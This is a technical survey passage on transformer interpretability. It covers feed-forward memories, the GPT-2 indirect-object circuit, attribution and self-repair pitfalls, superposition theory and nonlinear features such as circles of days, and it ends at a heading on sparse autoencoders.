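Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the feed-forward layer as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call the stored pattern $k_n$ a key and the output vector $v_n$ a value, though these are not the keys and values used in attention.

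They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 10 random neurons in each layer, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that occurred at least three times. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as texts about television shows. Removing the last word of an example also reduced the neuron's activation less in higher layers than in lower ones.

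However, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so even a neuron's strongest activations often didn't have a single meaning. Only one student labelled each neuron, and strong activations may not represent the weaker ones that make up much of a neuron's activity.

To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the output matrix and compared its top token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "each", and "each" was the next word in 68% of its 50 strongest examples, including one about bees and wasps that resemble each other. Matches may be rare in the lower layers because those layers use different directions from the output layer, which is also a problem for the logit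 lens.

A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's whole output was not the top token of any neuron in the layer. So even if each neuron had a clear meaning, you couldn't use a list of those meanings to work out what the layer as a whole predicts.

In their 2022 follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues looked at groups of tokens instead of just the top one and found that single neurons often promote a recognisable concept. They used this finding to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%. This is better evidence than the concept labels alone because it changed the model's behaviour.

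Later researchers have doubted whether neurons should be treated as the basic units. A network can store more features than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, reports that a token's score in an ordinary transformer is spread over about a thousand small contributions. He trained a different kind of model, whose units each switch clearly on or off. Most of its MLP units were selective detectors, but only about half had outputs that corresponded to a category of words, so a unit can detect something definite without promoting any particular tokens. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that ordinary neurons compare well with the learned dictionaries that many researchers now use instead.

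### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to trace a complete behaviour. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

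Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's output with the output it produced on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's queries, and blocked it from passing through other heads. A large drop in the logit difference meant the path was important.

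In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps are as follows.

1. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Some induction heads do the same job by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", four "S-inhibition heads" read this record from the second "John" (the S stands for subject). They change the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John".
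3. Three "name mover heads" at "to" therefore attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the output.

Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names by giving them one name at a time. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads transmit both the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. Altering the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads' role here is surprising because they usually raise the score of the token they attend to.

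The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with an average, the logit difference was still 87% of the original. This is weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without several groups of heads came even closer to the full model. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the original difference. They also left all the MLPs in place, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

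Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead made it slightly more accurate. As they admit, someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

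Researchers still often use this task to study models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study when GPT-2 small fails, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is much lower than 99.3%, perhaps because it's easier to rank the correct name above the other name than above the whole vocabulary. It's less clear whether larger models use the same circuit. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads that directly affected the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

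### Recalling a fact

In the name task, the answer is already in the text, but to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model has to get the answer from its weights. The causal mask prevents later words from affecting the vector at "Tower", so that vector is the same whether the text goes on to mention the city, the architect or the height. If the model retrieves facts at that position, it has to do so without information from later words about which fact is needed.

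This seems to be roughly what happens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes a process in which attributes of the subject gather at the subject's position, and attention at particular layers carries them to the last position. *MicroLens* (2026), which applies two lenses to the vector at every layer and position, reports direct observations of this "handoff".

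Patching can test such an account. If you replace the vector at "Tower" with the vector for the Colosseum before the information moves to the last position, the answer should change to "Rome". Replacing it afterwards should make little difference. Patching the last position should have little effect before the information arrives, but should change the answer afterwards.

Which component supplies the facts may depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on the attention and MLP parts of several models. In GPT-type models, MLPs in early layers played a key role, which fits the idea that MLPs act as memories. In Qwen-based models, attention mattered more. The handoff may therefore apply to more models than the claim that MLPs store the facts.

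Direct logit attribution would miss much of this process. An MLP that retrieves "Paris" at "Tower" adds nothing to the vector at "of", so its direct contribution to the prediction is zero, and the method attributes the whole contribution to the head that later copies the information.

### Components that lower a score

Some components lower the answer's score. In the name task, Wang and colleagues found two that do this even though they also attend to "Mary", and called them "negative name mover heads". When they reversed the sign of these heads' output, the heads copied names 98% of the time.

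McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, named the more general pattern. If the model is already about to predict a token that occurs earlier in the text, a head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. This can be useful because many heads copy. Without something to counter them, a model might repeat words too confidently, and training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads help the model hedge in this way, which would give them a similar purpose to the entropy neurons. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that late MLPs also tend to lower the score of whichever token is most likely.

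Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that suppression can also make a model wrong. They asked models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families of 2024 how many times a letter occurs in a word, with correct answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", whatever the word.

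Yet at the word's last token, probes could recover the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words that weren't in their training data. This held whether or not the model answered correctly. The probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The last layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama, almost all of the increase came from the final MLP, while in Qwen the last two layers' MLPs and the final attention heads all contributed. Larger models of up to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did versions trained to follow instructions.

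Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The evidence for suppression is weaker than it looks, because they measured the gap between the wrong and right answers only on questions the model got wrong. On those questions the wrong answer has to be ahead at the end, so if the lens gives both answers little probability in the middle layers, the gap will grow even if no component has suppressed anything.

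The first half is also uncertain, because a probe, like a trained lens, could compute the count itself from information about the word's spelling. Patching gave some independent support, since restoring one head in Qwen's last layer to its state on a correctly answered prompt made the answer worse. To settle the question, one could remove the late components and check whether the models then count correctly.

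### Why direct attribution can mislead

Direct attribution correctly accounts for the final sum, but it is easy to mistake this for an account of what caused the answer.

Much of what components do affects the output only through other components. The S-inhibition heads are essential in the name task, but they work by changing where the name movers attend. Multiplying their output by $W_U$ would show only a side effect. A component's direct effect can even have the opposite sign to its total effect. Suppose a component writes (−1, 0), which lowers the difference between Paris and Lyon by 1 before normalisation. If a later head reads this vector and adds (3, 0) in response, the total effect is to raise the difference by 2.

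*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls interpretations based on such side effects "illusory" and says many studies still justify them only by how plausible the results look. It recommends following the path the component actually uses. If an MLP affects the output mainly through a later head, this means multiplying the MLP's output by that head's OV product before applying $W_U$. If the MLP affects only where a head attends, it means examining the attention scores instead.

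Large contributions can also cancel each other. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information from the stream by reading it and writing its negative, perhaps to free space for other information. If one head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 3, both look important, although their contributions sum to zero.

Ablation instead measures the effect of removing a component, but later layers may compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight "backup" heads took over. Several of these heads had behaved quite differently before. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spares. But *The Hydra Effect* found that when one attention layer is removed, another compensates, even in models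 trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a special task. They found that later layers compensated for the missing head across these models. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the later layers overcorrected.

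Part of the repair needs no spare component, because removing an output also changes the normalisation. In the table above, the MLP contributes 0.5 to the difference between Paris and Lyon, so removing it would leave 1.5 if the normalisation stayed the same. But the remaining vector, (3, 1), is shorter than (4, 2), so normalisation shrinks it less and gives about (2.12, 0.71). The difference therefore rises from 2 to about 2.12, making Paris slightly more likely relative to Lyon even though the removed component favoured Paris.

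Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small groups of neurons. If a neuron normally cancels part of a head's output, removing the head leaves it less to cancel, so the total changes by less than the head's direct contribution. They speculate that self-repair may also result from layers refining a prediction step by step, since a layer that corrects errors in the current prediction would also correct an error caused by an ablation.

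A small effect from an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component was unimportant in the original run. Researchers can reduce the problem by patching a single path or by holding later components fixed, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Holding later components fixed isolates what the ablated component contributed in that run, whereas an ablation that lets them respond also includes any compensation they make for its absence.

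### Models with several residual streams

All of this assumes one residual stream per position. Some recent designs, known as hyper-connections, keep several in parallel and mix them at every layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied a version in which the state at each position is a matrix $X$ with one row of d numbers for each of n streams. A layer $F$ updates it by

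$$X^{\text{new}} = H_{\text{res}}\, X + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\, F(H_{\text{pre}}\, X).$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into the layer's single input vector, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with each other. Every later layer therefore remixes a component's output, which in an ordinary transformer would stay in the sum unchanged until the end.

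Peng and colleagues say that most interpretability methods don't transfer directly to such models. But direct attribution needs only a small change. If the mixing matrices are held at their values from the run, the final state is still a sum of one term per component, with each term multiplied by the mixing matrices of later layers.

The version they studied makes this easier still, because each row and column of $H_{\text{res}}$ adds up to 1, so mixing doesn't change the total across streams. Say a layer writes 3 into one entry of the first stream and 1 into the same entry of the second. If the next layer gives each stream 60% of its own value and 40% of the other's, the entries become 2.2 and 1.8, which still add up to 4. If the output layer reads the sum of the streams, each component's contribution is its ordinary contribution multiplied by the sum of the entries of $H_{\text{post}}$.

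The middle layers are harder to interpret, because there are now several vectors at each position, and similar vectors can have different effects. Peng and colleagues trained a model of 781 million parameters with four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They set two streams to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the prediction this repaired. With streams 1 and 3 set to zero, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average and restoring stream 1 repaired 67%, although the two held similar representations in many layers. The model is too weak for a study of factual recall, because it answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly.

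## How many meanings fit in one vector (from 2022)

Researchers often treat a residual-stream vector as a sum of meaningful parts, such as one for the word "Aunt" and another for a sad mood. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two assumptions behind this view.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction, and that the vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If there are m features with directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and strengths $z_1, \dots, z_m$, then

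$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, a_i.$$

Most of the strengths are 0 for any given text. The computation that detects a feature in the text can be arbitrarily complicated, since only the step from strengths to vector has to be linear.

The superposition hypothesis adds that m, the number of features, is larger than d, the number of dimensions. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A model with only a few features could give each a perpendicular direction, and a network could also pack several values into one number without using directions at all, as 0.3702 can store both 37 and 2. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to use such codes rarely, because a neuron can pick out a direction with a single dot product, but unpacking the digits would require other layers.

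The paper also gives a simple reason to suspect superposition. Language models can state facts about people with modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, and there are presumably more such people than a model has neurons.

What counts as a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They prefer the third but aren't confident in it.

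### Almost perpendicular directions

Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

To read feature $i$ from the vector, take the dot product with its direction. If all directions have length 1, the result is

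$$a_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\, (a_i \cdot a_j).$$

The first term is the correct answer and the rest is interference. With k other features active at strength 1, the interference is a sum of k random numbers, each with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The sum's typical size therefore grows as $\sqrt{k}$ and equals about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

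Suppose a model stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions and treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that the feature is present.

| Other active features | Typical interference | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | about 32 in a million |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | about 159,000 in a million |

With 64 active features, nearly all the readings are usable. With 1,024, the model would detect over a hundred times as many features as the text contains. Typical interference depends on how many features are active, and hardly at all on how many are stored. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning each text activates a small share of them.

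The number of available directions depends heavily on how much overlap is acceptable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound that if you choose $m$ directions at random in $d$ dimensions, the chance that at least one pair has a cosine above $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. In 4,096 dimensions, all pairs among 10,000 random directions would stay within a limit of 0.1 with a probability of at least 87%. If the limit is 0.2, all pairs among $10^{17}$ random directions would stay within it with a probability of at least 97%.

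Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to estimate the limit that real models use from the similarities between their token embeddings. He took the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, on the assumption that pairs above this value (such as "cat" and "cats") are similar for a good reason. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this would be about 0.03. The dozens of open models he measured fell into two groups, one with values below 0.1 (mostly around 0.09 or less) and the other with values above 0.2. Nearly all the models in the second group tie their embedding and unembedding matrices.

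So the embeddings in the first group are nearly perpendicular, though less so than random vectors. Guha's step from embeddings to features is more doubtful. He acknowledges that the same limit may not apply to features in the middle layers, and a small error in the limit would change the capacity estimate enormously.

### Toy models of superposition

Directions with little overlap exist, but a network has to learn them during training. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it would by building networks so small that they knew every feature in advance.

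The input $x$ is a list of m feature strengths. Each is 0 with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to d numbers and tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\, (x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

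where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, a number that the researchers choose.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like the sum of two terms,

$$\sum_i I_i\, (1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first term of the loss falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises when two directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the best solution keeps the d most important features and drops the others. With the ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative value into 0.

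A small example shows why sparsity matters. Take a vector with a single entry and two equally important features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could reserve the entry for the first feature and always output p for the second, which gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. Or it could store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. This works unless both are active, in which case they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so the average squared error is $2p^2$. If p is 0.5, reserving the entry is better (0.25 against 0.5). If p is 0.1, sharing it is better (0.02 against 0.09). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, where the better solution switches abruptly.

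Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, and trained ten networks at each setting. Depending on the setting, the second feature was left out, shared the dimension with the first, or took up the whole dimension. They compared the boundaries between these outcomes to the phase changes of water. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath analysed the two-feature case exactly and found that some of the changes are gradual. He also found another solution, in which the two features point the same way.

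With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the networks behaved as follows.

- When features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

In larger networks, the less important features started sharing dimensions first.

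When all features were equally important and equally sparse, the arrangements became surprisingly regular. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a particular shape.

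| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves as they repel each other. The networks mostly divided their 30 dimensions into small groups at right angles to each other, so features in different groups didn't interfere with each other.

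Unequal features distort the shapes, and a large enough difference produces a new arrangement. In one experiment, five equally sparse features formed a pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the others moved into its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

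Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network handled more than 20 by using neurons that each responded to several features, though this caused some errors.

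### From toy models to real ones

Several researchers, including two at OpenAI, reproduced the main toy results, so there is little doubt about what these networks do, but it's much less clear what carries over to language models. Toy features are independent by design, and the toy networks are trained to reconstruct all of them, whereas a language model only has to predict text. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry looked almost "too elegant to be true" and expected it to generalise less well than superposition itself.

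"Toy Models of Superposition" cites neurons in real models that respond to several unrelated things, as the theory predicts. But this is weak evidence, because such neurons can also occur without superposition. If a network stores two features in two neurons along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same toy model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with almost none, although nothing distinguished the features beforehand. As the width grew, more features got a direction, until every feature had one. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

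$$d^* \sim k \log \frac{m}{k},$$

where k is the average number of active features. For 50 active features, the right-hand side is about 265, and for 100 it's about 460 (the actual widths differ by a constant factor). Beyond this point, the loss falls in proportion to 1/d, as the interference arithmetic would suggest. An approximation that treats the stored directions as random predicted the results well, so the precise shapes seem to matter mainly in small networks.

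When features differed in frequency, the more frequent ones got directions first. If language models behave similarly, a wider model should represent rarer features and also read the common ones more accurately.

### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues pointed out that the linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. The first, which they call linear representation, is that the vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. The second, which they call linear accessibility, is that a later layer can recover each feature with a single dot product. They proved that linear accessibility requires many more dimensions.

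Results from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, show that about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover any k active features out of m if any recovery method is allowed. The compressed sensing method searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce exactly the observed vector, which takes much more computation than a dot product.

For linear recovery, let $b_i$ be the vector that reads feature $i$, and require every reading to be within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ of the true strength, whichever k features are active. Garg and colleagues proved that, leaving out constants that depend on $\varepsilon$,

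$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; d \;\lesssim\; k^2 \log m,$$

where the left side is always necessary and the right side is always enough. (The lower bound assumes that k isn't too large compared with m.) The number of stored features enters only through a logarithm, so it can be exponential in d. The number of active features is roughly squared.

The upper bound is easier to prove. If no two directions have a cosine above $\varepsilon/k$, then k active features can't shift a reading by more than $\varepsilon$, even if all their errors have the same sign. Random directions meet this condition once d is about $k^2 \log m$.

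The proof of the lower bound uses a table of all the dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others small, and Noga Alon proved that such a table needs a high rank. But the table's rank can't exceed d, so if d is too small, any large enough group of features includes a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least 2k other features interfere this much with some feature's reading. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, so a text that activates exactly those k causes an error larger than $\varepsilon$.

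Adding a bias and a ReLU after the dot product doesn't change this scaling. The ReLU helped in the toy models because it removes small errors completely, but it can't undo large ones. If an absent feature has a higher reading than a present one, any function that preserves the order of the readings will leave the absent feature's reading at least as high.

These are worst-case results, and a text that activates the k most damaging features may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixed the set of active features and asked how often randomly chosen directions would fail. Without other noise, the chance of an error above $\varepsilon$ in any reading is at most $\delta$ if

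$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

This grows with k instead of k². For a million features, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Active features | Worst-case guarantee | Vompa's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 22,000 dimensions | about 1,500 |
| 100 | about 2.2 million | about 15,300 |

With 100 active features, the worst-case construction needs more dimensions than there are features, so it is useless. Vompa's formula allows 26 active features in 4,096 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features are typically active in a large model, so we can't tell from these numbers whether its features are linearly accessible.

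Capacity also grows more slowly if adding features makes more of them active at once. If each feature is active in one text out of 10,000, an average text has 100 active features when the model has a million, and 1,000 when it has ten million. Elhage and colleagues concluded from compressed sensing that, at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of features that fit grows only in proportion to d.

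### Different directions for reading and writing

In these theorems, the vector $a_i$ that represents a feature can differ from the vector $b_i$ that reads it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3 has the vector

$$2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(1, 1) = (5, 3).$$

Reading "cat" with its own direction gives 5, because "happy" interferes. Reading it with (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, which is the correct strength. Reading "happy" with (0, 1) gives 3. These readings are accurate even though the two directions overlap a lot (their cosine is 0.71), because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

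Garg and colleagues constructed extreme cases in which all the features' directions are nearly parallel to each other and each is nearly perpendicular to the vector that reads it. These cases require long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error limit is small, each feature's direction must nearly match the vector that reads it, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

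To steer a model, researchers should add the vector that represents a feature, rather than the vector a probe uses to read it. In the example, adding the probe (1, −1) to the stream would raise "cat" by 2 and lower "happy" by 1, because (1, −1) = 2 (1, 0) − (1, 1). So if steering with a probe's direction fails or has odd side effects, the model may still represent the feature linearly.

Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. If a matrix $M$ connects two layers, the connection from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is $b_j^{\top} M a_i$, and some of these numbers may be nonzero only because the directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such accidental connections a central obstacle to describing a model's mechanisms in general, rather than explaining its behaviour on one prompt.

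### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December, and this changes which arrangement is best.

Suppose two features always occur together, each with a strength of 1, and both have the one-dimensional direction 0.71 ($1/\sqrt{2}$). Each feature's reading is half its own strength plus interference equal to half the other's strength, so it is correctly 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is. The squared weights add up to 1, while they would add up to 2 if each feature had its own dimension. If only one feature were present, both readings would be 0.5.

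Elhage and colleagues had already experimented with correlated features. Their networks tended to put these features at right angles, placed them side by side when there wasn't enough room, and sometimes merged them into one. The networks placed features that never occur together in opposite directions.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which ones occurred in each passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and restore these lists.

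Words with related meanings formed clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they returned when training penalised large weights. Arrangements in which correlated words help to restore each other need smaller weights, so the penalty favours them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" near December. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they analysed the word lists directly, without any network, so the pattern comes from which months people mention together.

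This structure also depends on how many dimensions are available. In an artificial test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions stored the features in opposite pairs, and in networks with 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

These networks restore lists of words rather than predict text, so they show only that correlations are enough to produce clusters and circles like those in language models. They also suggest that arithmetic based on random directions is too pessimistic for common combinations of features and too optimistic for unusual ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a model can't rely on the usual association with December.

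### What probes and steering show

Garg and colleagues list many different properties that linear probes have recovered from neural networks, including the sentiment of a text and the state of a game. These results are evidence of linear accessibility. Steering tests the other claim, that adding a direction adds the feature. For example, adding a single direction in the looped transformers of Liang and colleagues made a used-up relation usable again.

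These results support the linear picture for the features researchers have tested. But researchers tend to choose properties they can name and label, and a simple probe can succeed even when a feature doesn't lie along a single line.

Suppose a model spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. A probe that points towards Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days. With a threshold of 0.8, it identifies Wednesday perfectly. Seven such probes would identify every day, but you would have to compare their directions to notice the circle.

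### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension and can't be split into simpler, separate ones.

A circle suits the days of the week because Monday follows Sunday, and a straight line would put them at opposite ends. Adding two days is a rotation by about 103 degrees from any starting day, so getting from Saturday to Monday needs no special rule.

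Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles when they answer questions about adding days or months. This goes beyond the finding of Prieto and colleagues, because word statistics could explain why a circle forms but do not show whether a model calculates with it.

They also report that the circles respect a continuous notion of time, which suggests that positions between two days mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges this reading. The researchers took 16-token excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and projected the vectors at that last token onto the plane of the circle. The points were scattered. The text before the weekday could have moved its vector towards a neighbouring day, or it could have moved the vectors for all seven days by the same amount. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the weekday in each excerpt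 with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors.

They concluded that context mainly shifts all the weekdays together and doesn't systematically rotate them into the gaps. This doesn't refute the results on calendar arithmetic, since a model might still use the gaps when a question requires it. But it suggests that in ordinary text the circle works more like seven separate points than a continuous dial. The linear picture also predicts a common shift, because in that picture the context adds its own vector regardless of the day.

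### Curves for counting characters

A character count can take many more values than the seven days of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to track the line's length by adding up token lengths.

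Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count as a position on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" these curves as part of calculating the prediction.

A model can tell many values apart more easily when their vectors lie along a curve instead of a straight line. If 100 counts lie on a line and no vector is longer than 1, neighbouring counts are only about 0.02 apart. Around a circle of radius 1 they would be about 0.06 apart, and a curve that winds through more dimensions can separate them further. Nearby counts still have similar vectors, so a small error in the vector gives a count close to the correct one.

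Families of sparse features divide the curve into sections, with each feature active over part of the range. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that respond when the animal is in a particular place. One can therefore describe the same vectors as a single curved feature or as many overlapping ordinary ones. The single curved feature is a shorter description and shows the order of the counts. The overlapping features fit the original hypothesis better, but listing them separately doesn't show that they belong together.

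T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the same structure in open models. It reports features whose activity peaks at one position in the line and then falls, so they encode position nonlinearly. Automatically generated labels for these features often did not describe their role in counting.

### How much of the linear hypothesis survives?

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Engels and colleagues still treat the vector as a sum of features in superposition, but revise the hypothesis to allow features with several dimensions. A weekday then contributes a point in a plane instead of a multiple of one direction. Elhage and colleagues had allowed for such features in 2022, and noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. For example, the circle is linear if its two coordinates count as two features.

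That flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute. In the version that remains, separate features contribute separate vectors, which add up. This would be false if the vector one feature contributes depended heavily on which other features were present. The weekday experiment comes close to testing this, and its result favours addition.

There may be real exceptions elsewhere. Garg and colleagues cite 2024 work by Csordás and collaborators, which found that recurrent networks can learn to store sequences in a non-linear form. Garg and colleagues leave open how many features such codes could hold and when a later layer could still read them with a dot product.

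## Splitting vectors into features and tracing their effects (from 2023)

To train a probe, researchers need to know which property they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. But if a model's vectors are sums of feature directions, researchers may be able to recover those directions from the vectors alone, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Recovering them is an old problem called dictionary learning, and since 2023 researchers who study language models have mostly approached it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

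### How a sparse autoencoder works

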